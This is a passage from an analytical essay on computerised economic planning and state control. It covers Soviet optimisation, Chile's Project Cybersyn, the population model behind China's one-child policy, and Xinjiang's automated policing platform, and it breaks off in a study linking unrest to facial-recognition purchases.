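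A second result from the same day concerns Dantzig's simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans. In the furniture works, it could move from making nothing to making 60 tables, and then to the best plan. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports OpenAI's proof that in some problems the length of the shortest route between two corners exceeds any polynomial bound. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the result, because practical versions of the method don't keep strictly to the corners, and the number of dimensions in the smallest example has 10^19 digits.

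The strongly polynomial algorithm helps planners less than its fame might suggest. Nobody knew a factory's use of plywood to ten digits, so long numbers were never the main obstacle. "Polynomial" covers both n² and n^10, and the difference matters greatly with 12 billion variables. The result also applies only to linear problems, in which making twice as much takes twice the inputs. A regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even if it is nearly empty, and Shalizi points out that fixed costs like this are everywhere and make optimisation far harder.

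Even if all of that were solved and the plan took one second to compute, the algorithm would still need three lists: what each activity uses, what resources are available, and what each product is worth. Factory managers supplied the first two. Given the false figure of 3 sheets per table, a perfect algorithm returns 30 tables and 30 cabinets, with a proof that no plan is better. If Hayek was right about scattered knowledge, even honest managers could not have sent some of the figures, because they don't exist until people are choosing and trading.

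The third list is the objective, and a dictator doesn't solve that problem either. Shalizi argues that a dictator is no more able than anyone else to form real preferences over millions of goods, so he delegates most of the weights to the planning staff, who make them up or bargain over them. Like Hayek, Shalizi expects that a parliament would delegate the weights too. He adds that markets also apply weights, because they count only demand backed by money, so the whims of the rich can outweigh the needs of the poor.

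### Dictatorship before optimisation

In the Soviet Union, power was concentrated before computers could be used for planning, whereas the critics argue that computers lead to the concentration of power. The Party had abolished opposition, taken over industry and collectivised the farms before Kantorovich saw the plywood problem, without an optimal plan or a way to find one. When a scientist later offered its leaders a machine for planning better, they declined to fund most of it.

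Hayek's version of the argument fits the Soviet case better than the version about computers. He said that a single plan leads officials to treat doubt as disloyalty, and the rule that economists could use only approved statistics is close to what he described. But a plan and a police force were enough to bring this about. The belief that mathematics had produced the right answer played little part, and for years the authorities treated the mathematics itself as suspect.

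Kantorovich's work even pointed towards decentralisation. In *Red Plenty*, the economists around him want the state to set prices that reflect scarcity and then let enterprises buy and sell freely. Planners appointed by a dictatorship would still have chosen the weights behind those prices. But the officials who decided which factory got steel would have had much less to decide, which may be another reason why officials were unenthusiastic about the idea.

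Only powerful people could refuse openly. A finance minister could stop a network in committee, but a factory manager's only option was to lie, and shoppers had to queue. If managers had been able to say that a target was impossible without losing their jobs, the planners would have learned something from the refusal. Because managers had to hide their refusal, they sent Gosplan false figures instead.

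Soviet ministries could block the computer network because they handled the data and the leaders depended on them to carry out the plan. Officials may not always have this power, since a government that could collect its data without asking the people who have reasons to hide it would not face the same obstacle.

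## Chile: Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

In November 1971, about a year after the Politburo refused to fund OGAS in full, Chile's government began work on a computer system for its state industries. Salvador Allende, a socialist who had narrowly won the presidency in 1970, wanted to make Chile socialist by legal means while keeping elections and a free press. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes how the government replaced the firms' managers with appointees called interventors and divided the posts among the parties in its coalition. Some interventors were capable, but others were unqualified or corrupt. Workers also seized factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state took over in Allende's first year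 were on its original list.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at Corfo, the state development corporation. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to managing companies. The two men started what became Project Cybersyn, a name that combines "cybernetics" and "synergy". The standard history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

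When Beer explained the plan to Allende, the president asked for a decentralised system that would be open to workers' participation and free of bureaucracy. Beer's diagram had five levels, and he had reserved the top one for Allende. By Beer's account, Allende said "at last, the people" when they reached it, which was a democratic sentiment, although the design still put the president at the top.

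### Beer's theory of control

Beer defined control as a system's ability to regulate itself and survive changes around it. He thought control in the usual sense, where a superior dictates what everyone does, was oppressive and ineffective. His reason was the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many responses as the system it regulates has ways of going wrong. If a factory can have a hundred kinds of trouble and head office has ten standard orders, most kinds of trouble will get the wrong order. This resembles Hayek's point about local knowledge, although Hayek's answer was prices and Beer's was a different kind of organisation.

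Beer modelled that organisation on the human nervous system. In a state company, the individual plants were the first level and mostly ran themselves. The second level carried figures between the plants and up to the third, the operations manager, who ran the company from day to day. The fourth level planned for the future. The fifth, the interventor, set the company's general direction and production targets. The upper two levels stepped in only when the lower three could not solve a serious problem in time. Beer believed that the same structure recurred in the plant, the company, the industry and the nation, each nested inside the next.

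The autonomy in this model has limits. Beer wrote that one division must sometimes give way to the needs of others, and that only the top level could settle such conflicts. He called the freedom that remained "effective freedom" and, as Medina reads him, thought it could be calculated. It was mainly freedom to decide how to meet a target set by the top level. Allende saw no contradiction in this. He told the French writer Régis Debray that he favoured a centralised economy in which companies would carry out the government's production plans.

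### The four parts and the alert rule

Chile's national computer company had four mainframes and could spare Beer time on only one. The team therefore built its network from telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances. It found 400 unused in storage. This network, Cybernet, was to link every state company to the mainframe. A set of programs called Cyberstride would check the companies' figures for signs of trouble. An economic simulator, CHECO, would let officials test policies before adopting them, and an operations room would display the results.

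The rule that was meant to protect the factories worked as follows:

1. Engineers visited a factory, drew a flow chart of its production and picked about five indicators, such as its use of energy or raw materials. They set a normal range for each one, and a recovery time for fixing any problem. They also tracked the share of workers absent, as a measure of "social unease".
2. The factory sent in its figures by telex once a day.
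3. Cyberstride discarded the normal figures. It compared the others with past data to judge whether each was a one-off, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.
4. If something looked wrong, only the interventor got an alert, and could deal with the problem in any way.
5. If the problem outlasted the recovery time, the alert went up to the committee for that industry.
6. If the committee failed too, the alert went to Corfo's general management. In the worst cases Corfo's top officials would meet in the operations room and might move resources from elsewhere.

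Suppose a textile mill normally makes 9,000 to 11,000 metres of cloth a day and has a recovery time of five days. One day it makes only 7,000. If a loom has broken, the mill can repair it within five days and the textile committee never gets an alert. If the mill has run out of cotton and can't solve the problem in that time, the committee gets an alert and can look for cotton elsewhere. The same software would let the committee supervise the mill closely if the recovery time were an hour, and would leave the mill almost independent if it were a year. The mill's freedom therefore depended on the recovery time the engineers chose, and Beer called choosing it "designing freedom".

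In practice the staff did not follow the rule. According to telexes from the project team that Medina found, when Cyberstride flagged a figure, someone at the computer company alerted the factory, Corfo's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, all at once. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that his office sent the results to Corfo without telling the interventors. Either way, the factory lost its head start, which no law or technical barrier protected. The project used a single computer in Santiago, so the centre always had the figures first.

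### The October strike

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truckers began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined in. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and separate ones for transport, energy, food and other supplies, and connected them by telex. Corfo's telex room became the command centre for industry. Its staff passed messages from factories short of fuel to companies that could help, and tracked which roads were open and where the available trucks were. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at Corfo, recalled that it let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the strike. He also valued the written record, which let officials go back and correct mistakes.

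Medina considers the network vital to the government's survival. Cosma Shalizi is more sceptical in his notes on *Project Cybersyn* (2022). He points out that the coordination seems to have made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have been enough. The strike ended in a political compromise that brought senior military officers into the cabinet. Shalizi accepts that the telexes gave Allende more time and a stronger bargaining position, which seems about right. Workers also did much to keep the country running by defending their factories, adapting machines to new tasks and distributing goods themselves.

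During a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the network again helped officials find trucks and open roads. But it could not stop the opposition from attacking the vehicles that kept running, as Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book. By mid-August, 20 people had died.

### What worked by September 1973

| Part | State before the coup |
|---|---|
| Telex network | In regular use |
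| Cyberstride | Running, but too slow to give early warnings |
| CHECO | Still experimental |
| Operations room | A prototype that never went into operation |

In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some extent. Joining could mean little more than having a telex machine and sending figures irregularly. Cyberstride had produced its first results in March 1972, but jobs on the first mainframe could wait more than 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Shalizi judges that the delays still defeated the purpose of early warning and gave busy managers little reason to send their figures promptly.

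People remember Project Cybersyn for its operations room, with its ring of seven futuristic chairs. The room's screens showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The most useful product after the strike was probably a daily report on production and transport, which Corfo staff carried to the palace. The report's figures were a few days old, whereas the government's earlier statistics had taken six months.

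On 11 September 1973 the military overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried several times to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

### Run by computer, or run by workers?

The Chilean press discovered the project in January 1973. The magazine *Ercilla* called it Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the governing coalition was controlling them by computer. British science magazines called it too centralised. In a lecture that February, Beer replied that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He described the system as the people's tools, designed in consultation with workers.

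The way engineers chose the indicators counts heavily against Beer's claim. They were told to build the factory models with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. The engineers also used time analysis, which capitalist firms had developed to get more out of their workers, so a factory model could favour output over shop-floor conditions without anyone intending it.

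Beer tried to change this. After the October strike he argued that workers should control the system and model their own plants, since they knew the plants best. He had the operations room fitted with large buttons so that workers' committees could use it without typing. He had also proposed dials for households to show the government how satisfied they were. A few prototypes existed, but a dial can't convey why someone is satisfied or dissatisfied, and Weyl's complaint about formal channels applies to it. The training programmes for workers had barely begun when the coup ended them.

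Mademsa, a factory that made electrical equipment, offers some support for Beer. Its interventor reported that employees used the charted indicators to argue for bonuses, so the figures could strengthen workers who were allowed to see them. But Mademsa dropped the project once that interventor left.

The charge that a computer ran Chile is even less accurate. Cyberstride could flag a problem but couldn't issue orders. Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make state factories take part, and the team had to keep reminding managers to send their data. Some private factory owners asked to join because the telex machine was free. Medina also contrasts Cybersyn, which was designed to send only limited information upwards, with the Soviet approach of collecting large amounts of data to improve central plans.

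The critics had a stronger case about what the system might become. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build something similar. Beer himself warned that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if an old system of government adopted them without the rest of his design. Espejo had raised a deeper problem in his comments on the draft of Beer's lecture. He wrote that cybernetics dealt with control, but that there was also "the problem of power", and ignoring it could lead to repression. Beer answered that he couldn't write his next book in one lecture.

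Most of the restraints on Allende's government were outside the computer system. Rod Thomas, a management scholar at Northumbria University, concludes that its leaders were not hostile to political freedom or democracy. Because opposition magazines could attack Cybersyn in print and truckers could strike against the government that was building it, a weak alert rule mattered less.

### What Cybersyn can prove

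*Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), an article from the American free-market foundation FEE, opens with Cybersyn as a cautionary tale. It describes a computerised system for coordinating the entire economy, then price controls, shortages, black markets and the coup. The apparent lesson is that central planning could not do what markets do, but the article does not mention that Chile never finished the system.

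Cybersyn also never calculated a plan. It had no objective to maximise, and when it flagged a shortage of cotton, people had to find the cotton. The price controls that FEE mentions would have caused shortages however good the factory data were, because buyers want more than producers will supply when the legal price is too low. Meanwhile, the United States was cutting off aid and bank credit, and strikes were blocking deliveries. Nobody can tell from this record what a finished Cybersyn would have done in calmer conditions. Comparing the factories that joined with those that didn't would also mislead, since Allende's figures imply that those that joined earned nearly three times as much on average. FEE's main argument comes from Mises and Hayek and does not depend on the Chilean case.

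Cybersyn's socialist admirers have the same problem. The October strike showed that fast communication helps in an emergency, when a government knows what it wants and has few trucks. It did not show that such a system could decide what a country should produce. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) makes a more modest case for the project, as a feedback system that collected data from many places, sent only selected problems to higher levels and left decisions to people.

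Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering version of what companies now call a dashboard, and that calling it a decentralised planning system is "nonsense". If it had become important, he argues, managers would have had reasons to falsify their figures, as Soviet managers did. But he notes that the software would now run on anyone's phone, so each factory could have its own detector. That would make Beer's alert rule much easier to follow, because a mill's managers could hold back their figures until the recovery time ran out. They would still need some assurance that nobody in the capital could shorten that time.

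## China: the population model behind the one-child policy

By 1980, China's leaders had a computed recommendation from Song Jian, a missile scientist who treated population as something a government could steer. It was that nearly every couple should have only one child, and the leaders enforced something close to it for the next 35 years. By contrast, Soviet leaders declined to pay for Glushkov's network, and Chile's Cybersyn never calculated a plan.

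The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and her book *Just One Child*, attributes much of the policy to Song's mathematics. Other scholars think the leaders had already made up their minds and used the model only to justify their decision.

### Birth planning before the model

In 1957 Mao Zedong complained that China had plans for making cloth, tables and steel but none for producing humans, and called this anarchism. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that compulsory limits followed in the early 1970s. A campaign called "later, longer, fewer" told couples to marry later, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local birth-planning workers kept records of women's contraception and even their menstrual cycles. Some factories had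 quotas for babies as well as for goods. Officials harassed women who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to an abortion.

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates at each age continued. In China it fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, one of the fastest falls in history.

Deng Xiaoping's government wanted even fewer births. Its goal was an income of $1,000 per person by 2000, later cut to $800, and a smaller population looked like a quick way to reach it. In 1978 a Party document told couples that one child was best and two the most they should have.

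### How Song's model worked

Song had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the field that Stafford Beer applied to factories, and worked in the ministry that built China's missiles. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains that he had few rivals because Mao's campaigns had all but destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists had kept working. Song was also a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

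His model divides the population by age. Each year the survivors get a year older, and the newborns join at age zero. If p(a, t) is the number of people of age a at time t, and μ(a) is the death rate at that age, then

∂p/∂a + ∂p/∂t = −μ(a) p(a, t)

This means only that a group of people shrinks through deaths as it ages. A second equation supplies the newborns:

p(0, t) = β(t) ∫ k(a) h(a) p(a, t) da

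The sum runs over the childbearing ages. Here k(a) is the share of people of age a who are women, h(a) describes how women spread their births over those ages, and β(t) is the average number of children per woman. Control theorists look for a quantity they can adjust, such as the angle of a missile's fins, and in Song's model that quantity was β. The objective was to minimize the gap between the projected population and a target population.

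A hypothetical country, much simpler than China, illustrates what such a model can and can't be used to decide. The country has 400 million children, 300 million parents and 200 million grandparents. In each generation the children pair off and have children, the parents become grandparents, and the grandparents die.

| Children per couple | Now | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
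| Two | 900 million | 1,100 million | 1,200 million | 1,200 million |
| One | 900 million | 900 million | 700 million | 350 million |
| One for a generation, then two | 900 million | 900 million | 800 million | 600 million |

Under the two-child rule, the population keeps growing for two generations because so many people are still young. This was a difficulty for China, where the large generation of the 1960s was about to start having children. The table alone can't determine which rule is best, because that depends on the population target. A target of 700 million after two generations requires one child per couple, and 1,200 million requires two.

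After two generations of the one-child rule, this country has 400 million grandparents, 200 million parents and 100 million children. The model predicts this age structure as easily as the total population, but the age structure doesn't affect an objective that depends only on the total.

### The target and the other guesses

The theory's most solid result was a critical fertility rate, above which a population eventually grows and below which it eventually shrinks. *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* derives a formula for it, says this ends years of guesswork by demographers, and puts China's rate at 2.17. A rough calculation gives the same figure. With 106 boys born for every 100 girls, women need 2.06 children on average to have one daughter each, and if one girl in twenty dies before she can become a mother, they need about 2.17.

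A two-child limit would therefore have eventually ended population growth. Song's group needed a much lower population target to conclude that couples should have only one child. They claimed that China, which already had nearly a billion people, would have an optimal population of 700 million or less in about 2080. The Heritage Foundation's *An Economic and Humanitarian Case for Pressing China* describes the path they thought best, in which every couple would be limited to one child by 1985 and fertility would return to 2.1 children per woman after 20 to 40 years.

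The target of 700 million was the weakest part of the model. Setting an ideal population for 2080 meant guessing a century ahead how much food, water and industry China would have, and deciding how well people ought to live. Whyte and colleagues call the group's claims pseudo-scientific and trace them to Western warnings of the 1970s, especially *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome on the dangers of growth. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a blog post sympathetic to the Club, disputes the connection. Greenhalgh had written that Song picked up the Club's ideas at a control-theory congress in Helsinki in 1978. According to the post, the proceedings contain 294 papers but no session on population growth and no mention of Song, though he may have been in the audience. This is a reasonable correction to the story of the congress, but it doesn't answer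 the objection that the target was a guess.

The starting data were poor too. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, calls them "faulty and inadequate", and Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that China had no reliable population figures at the time. The frightening projections also depended on future fertility. If women kept having about three children each, China could in theory reach three billion people before 2100. But by 1979 the fertility rate was already below three, having halved in nine years.

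The last assumption was that a government could set β at all, as an engineer sets a fin.

### Three proposals in Chengdu

*The Experiment of Eight Million People* (Riley, 2017) describes three plans considered at a December 1979 conference on birth policy in Chengdu. Liu Zheng proposed banning third births and strongly encouraging couples to stop at one. Song wanted a one-child rule for everyone. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial Party school in Shanxi, wanted to keep allowing two children but strengthen the rules on late marriage and spacing between births.

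Liang's plan changed the timing of births (h in the model) instead of β, the term Song's plan changed. If women have the same two children several years later, fewer children are born each year and fewer generations are alive at once. Later research by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh found that two children with spacing could have brought China close to replacement fertility. Liang also warned of what he called the 4-2-1 problem, in which one working couple has four parents and a child to support.

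Liang had worked out his projections by hand. Song had some of China's first computer models of population, a famous mentor and friends in high office, and by Greenhalgh's account his presentations dazzled their audiences. Senior officials who favoured one child, such as Li Xiannian and Chen Muhua, used his graphs to win over others. The Seneca Effect points out that pencil and paper were enough to produce these curves. The computer sped up the arithmetic but did not make the 700 million figure any sounder, and few people in his audiences were in a position to question that figure.

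In September 1980 every newspaper carried an open letter from the leadership to Party members. It warned that without urgent action the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century, above the official limit of 1.2 billion.

### Enforcement

Couples now needed a permit to have a child. City workers who broke the rules could lose their jobs, and women had regular compulsory examinations to detect unauthorised pregnancies. In some villages officials forced women onto trucks and took them to have abortions or sterilisations.

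In 1983, the worst year, the central government sent 138,000 doctors and nurses and 1.37 million propagandists into the countryside with strict targets for sterilisation. Its directive left out the usual warning against coercion, and local officials raised the targets to show their enthusiasm. That year, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. White writes that some of the women had finished having children long before and were already using contraception.

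Even this did not give the government control of β. Fertility dropped in 1980, rose again, and fluctuated for most of the decade. The government had partly caused the rise. It had stopped pressing people to marry late, and a new marriage law in 1980 made it easier to register younger couples, so the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. According to Whyte and colleagues, earlier marriage explains at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

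Villagers hid pregnancies, bribed officials and sometimes attacked them. Some killed newborn daughters or, in later years, aborted female foetuses, so that their one permitted child would be a son. From the late 1980s, officials who missed their birth targets could lose promotion or their posts, however well their local economy did. Many then underreported births, much as Soviet managers had falsified their output, and the national statistics became less accurate. Fines for extra children became an important source of income for local governments, which gave them a reason to keep the policy regardless of how the population changed.

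### The trial in Yicheng

The minister in charge lost his job because of the anger over 1983, and in 1984 the leadership began to allow more exceptions. The most common exception let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. By the end of the 1980s, only about 35 per cent of the population lived under a strict one-child limit.

Liang used the opening to ask for a trial of his own plan. Zhao Ziyang, the premier, and Hu Yaobang, the Party's general secretary, agreed. In 1985 Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, began to let every couple have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Three other areas ran similar schemes, and the four areas together covered more than eight million people.

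Riley reports what researchers found in Yicheng two decades later. In 2006, 36 per cent of families had one child, 55 per cent had two and fewer than 4 per cent had more. The county had met its population target for 2000. Before the change, more than half of births had broken the rules, but over the whole trial about 95 per cent of couples complied. The ratio of boys to girls at birth was normal, while the national ratio was almost 117 boys to 100 girls. In a survey, 40 per cent of people in Yicheng were very satisfied with birth policy, compared with 29 per cent in a similar county nearby.

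Liang picked the county himself, partly for its good records, so this wasn't a randomised test. Chengde, another of the four areas, still had up to 119 boys per 100 girls, mostly because of a few poor mountain districts. Couples didn't have a free choice either, since the state still decided when they could marry and have children. But the results are strong evidence against the claim that only a one-child limit could hold the population down.

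The leadership mostly ignored the trial for the 30 years it ran. In 1988 the leadership cut the number of counties with two-child trials from 45 to 13. Demographers formally proposed a two-child policy in 2004 and 2009 without success, and Song personally intervened to defend the one-child limit as late as 2007.

In 2013 the government let couples have a second child if either partner was an only child. It expected one to two million extra births a year, but there were fewer than half a million. A third proposal from the demographers reached President Xi Jinping in 2015, and that October the government announced a two-child limit for everyone, almost 36 years after Liang's warning in Chengdu. A three-child limit followed in 2021. The fertility rate that year was 1.15, according to *Social norms and fertility intentions*, and *Kindergarten development and fertility intention* puts it at around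 1 by 2023. Song's path had relied on couples having more children again when planners wanted the rate back at 2.1.

### How many births did it prevent?

Chinese officials have credited the one-child policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the number to a government study from the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The study counted the gap between projected and actual births as 338 million births prevented. Officials later moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births prevented in the 1970s, and raised the total to 400 million.

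The line implies 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. By then, the average was 22 in 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory programme. Whyte and colleagues also calculate that at least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began, and they attribute most of the rest to economic growth.

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, reached a similar result with a different method. They compared China with a "synthetic China", an imaginary country that had neither the 1970s birth campaign nor the one-child policy. They found that the campaign made a large difference and the one-child policy a much smaller one. By their estimate, if China had kept the earlier rules and developed in the usual way, its fertility and population would have been statistically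 very similar to what they actually were.

A reply, *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objects that the study switches to a new comparison in 1979, starting from a fertility rate that the state had already forced down. Without any limits, births might have risen again. This is a fair objection about birth planning as a whole, and the total effect of compulsion may be large. But the choice in Chengdu was between a one-child limit and a two-child limit, both compulsory, and the studies by Whyte and Gietel-Basten both suggest that Song's plan achieved little more than Liang's would have.

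### Did the model cause the policy?

In her article, Greenhalgh writes that Song persuaded China's leaders that his solution "was the only way out". Her publisher goes further, saying that the engineers "hijacked" policymaking. White also writes that the scientists convinced Deng.

The Wikipedia article *One-child policy* cites several scholars who reject this account and say the idea came from Party leaders. One of them, Liang, was in Chengdu and had good reason to blame Song. Whyte's *Modifying China's One-Child Policy* describes the projections as the rationale the leaders were looking for.

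The dates mostly support the sceptics. The leadership was considering a one-child limit in 1978, and Li and Chen were making speeches for it by the spring of 1979. That year, before the open letter, abortions rose from 5.4 million to 7.9 million and female sterilisations more than doubled. Still, "one is best, two at most" allowed a second child, and Liu's proposal would have suited it well. Whyte notes that the new policy aimed to shrink the population eventually, whereas the old one had only slowed its growth. That aim is hard to explain without something like the 700 million target, so the model probably made an already harsh policy harsher. Whyte, Wang and Cai say the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear.

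If Greenhalgh is right, the case supports the argument that computation encourages coercion. In her account, leaders who might have settled for a two-child limit imposed a one-child limit because a calculation seemed to leave no alternative, and a better-looking graph persuaded them more than Liang's worry about old people. A strong profession of demographers, free to criticize the target in public, might have prevented the policy.

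If the sceptics are right, China's leaders chose coercion first and then looked for a calculation to justify it. The model still did harm, because it made their choice look like a scientific finding, which was harder to oppose. But better science would have done little to protect couples, since the leaders could have found another justification. Couples would have needed a way to refuse, through courts, elections or a right that officials had to respect.

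On either account, the state had its quotas, its inspectors and its records of women's cycles before Song made his population projections. Governments elsewhere heard the same warnings about population in the 1970s, but none of them limited couples to one child. The Seneca Effect reports that Mexico adopted measures to reduce births under the influence of a member of the Club of Rome, and that Western governments largely ignored the Club.

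## Xinjiang: automated policing and what AI does for autocracies

Local officials enforced the one-child policy by keeping records by hand and examining women in person. In Xinjiang, in north-west China, the authorities have automated much of this kind of work since 2016. Most of the country's 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live there. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data on everyone in the region and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites estimates that the government was holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

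Soviet planners depended on reports from factory managers, who had good reasons to lie. The platform avoided part of that problem because much of its data came directly from phones, cameras and meters.

### From a flag to a camp

In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connected officers to the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and could not see the central system, but the app's forms and source code showed what information officers had to collect and whom they had to investigate.

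Cameras, some with facial recognition, and checkpoints recorded people's movements. "Wifi sniffers" logged the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers, and drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also drew on records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. During home visits, officials added further details, including each person's blood type and height to the centimetre. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse these visits.

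One form had a menu of 36 "person types" that the authorities were watching. The platform also flagged people who had left their registered district, stayed abroad "for too long", dropped out of phone contact or bought petrol for somebody else's car. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. An officer could visit someone at home just because a relative had a new phone number.

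Officers received these cases as "investigative missions". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, an officer got the meter reading, went to ask about it and picked an answer from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint identified someone the platform had flagged, officers could receive orders through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

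Officials therefore decided whether to send a flagged person to a camp, but this gave people little protection. *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin* (ICIJ, 2019), a secret police document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained, covers one week of June 2017 in four southern prefectures. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. Excluding those 5,508, officials locked up 87 per cent of the people on the list.

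Human Rights Watch (2020) later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. Officials had given terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, and even those entries alleged no violence. They had detained one woman over four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, having too many children and being young. The detainees had no lawyer or trial, and police and other officials seem to have made the decisions alone, although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest.

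### How much of it was AI?

The part of the platform that outsiders have examined ran mostly on fixed "if a, then b" rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the platform sent an officer. Such rules need a large database but not machine learning, where software derives its own rules from examples. Machine learning did help to recognise faces, but outsiders don't know whether it also helped to decide whom to suspect, because the central system remains "largely a black box", according to Human Rights Watch. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who reviewed the leaked documents for ICIJ, described the platform as machine learning that substitutes for human judgment. Human Rights Watch, which had the app's code, thought the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

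The platform weighted people's tags. The June bulletin instructed prefectures to treat people according to the tags' "harmful weights", so several tags on one person could lead to harsher treatment. Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation, describes risk scoring on a 100-point scale. Such a score can be calculated by simple addition. People could not see or contest their scores.

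As far as anyone knows, the platform had no objective to maximise and did not calculate a plan. It was closer to Cyberstride, the Chilean program that flagged factories in trouble, but Cyberstride's designers wanted the factory to get the first alert. In Xinjiang, people could find out they had been flagged when an alarm went off. One man passed through checkpoints freely for a week after the police released him, then set off an alarm at a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day.

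Officers also sent back false reports. One official told Human Rights Watch that they had too many checks to do properly, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he agreed, record that all was well. The official also described arrest quotas, which led officers to pick up drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, and accuse them of extremism. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves. The sensors had reduced the need to rely on residents' reports, but officials now had strong reasons to falsify their own.

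### China's account and the UN's findings

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its London embassy said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism, and that trainees kept their personal freedom and could go home regularly. The embassy added that there had been no terrorist incidents in the three years since these measures began. In a March 2019 white paper, the government claimed that the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

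Rioters in the regional capital did kill nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghurs carried out several deadly attacks on civilians from 2013. But the leaked manual for the centres required double-locked dormitory doors and stays of at least a year, which is hard to reconcile with personal freedom. Even if the claim of three years without an attack is true, it would not show that the platform could identify terrorists, because a government that locked up several hundred thousand people almost at random would probably catch some would-be attackers among them.

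In August 2022 the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) published its own assessment. It found "serious human rights violations" in China's campaign against terrorism and extremism, and restrictions with "a discriminatory component", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*. It also judged allegations of torture, forced medical treatment and sexual violence credible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). It said the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

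### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The technology's own effect is hard to isolate in Xinjiang, because the government also ran the camps and sent 200,000 officials to visit homes. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied China as a whole. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, of which 28,023 were between security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

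They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, using an equation of this form:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls + error

Here i is a prefecture and t is a quarter of a year. The term γ(i) accounts for permanent differences between prefectures, and α(t) accounts for changes across China in each quarter. β measures the link between unrest in one quarter and purchases in the next. It was about 0.2, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by a fifth of a standard deviation the next quarter.

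Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the software purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when unrest also occurred elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it otherwise gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

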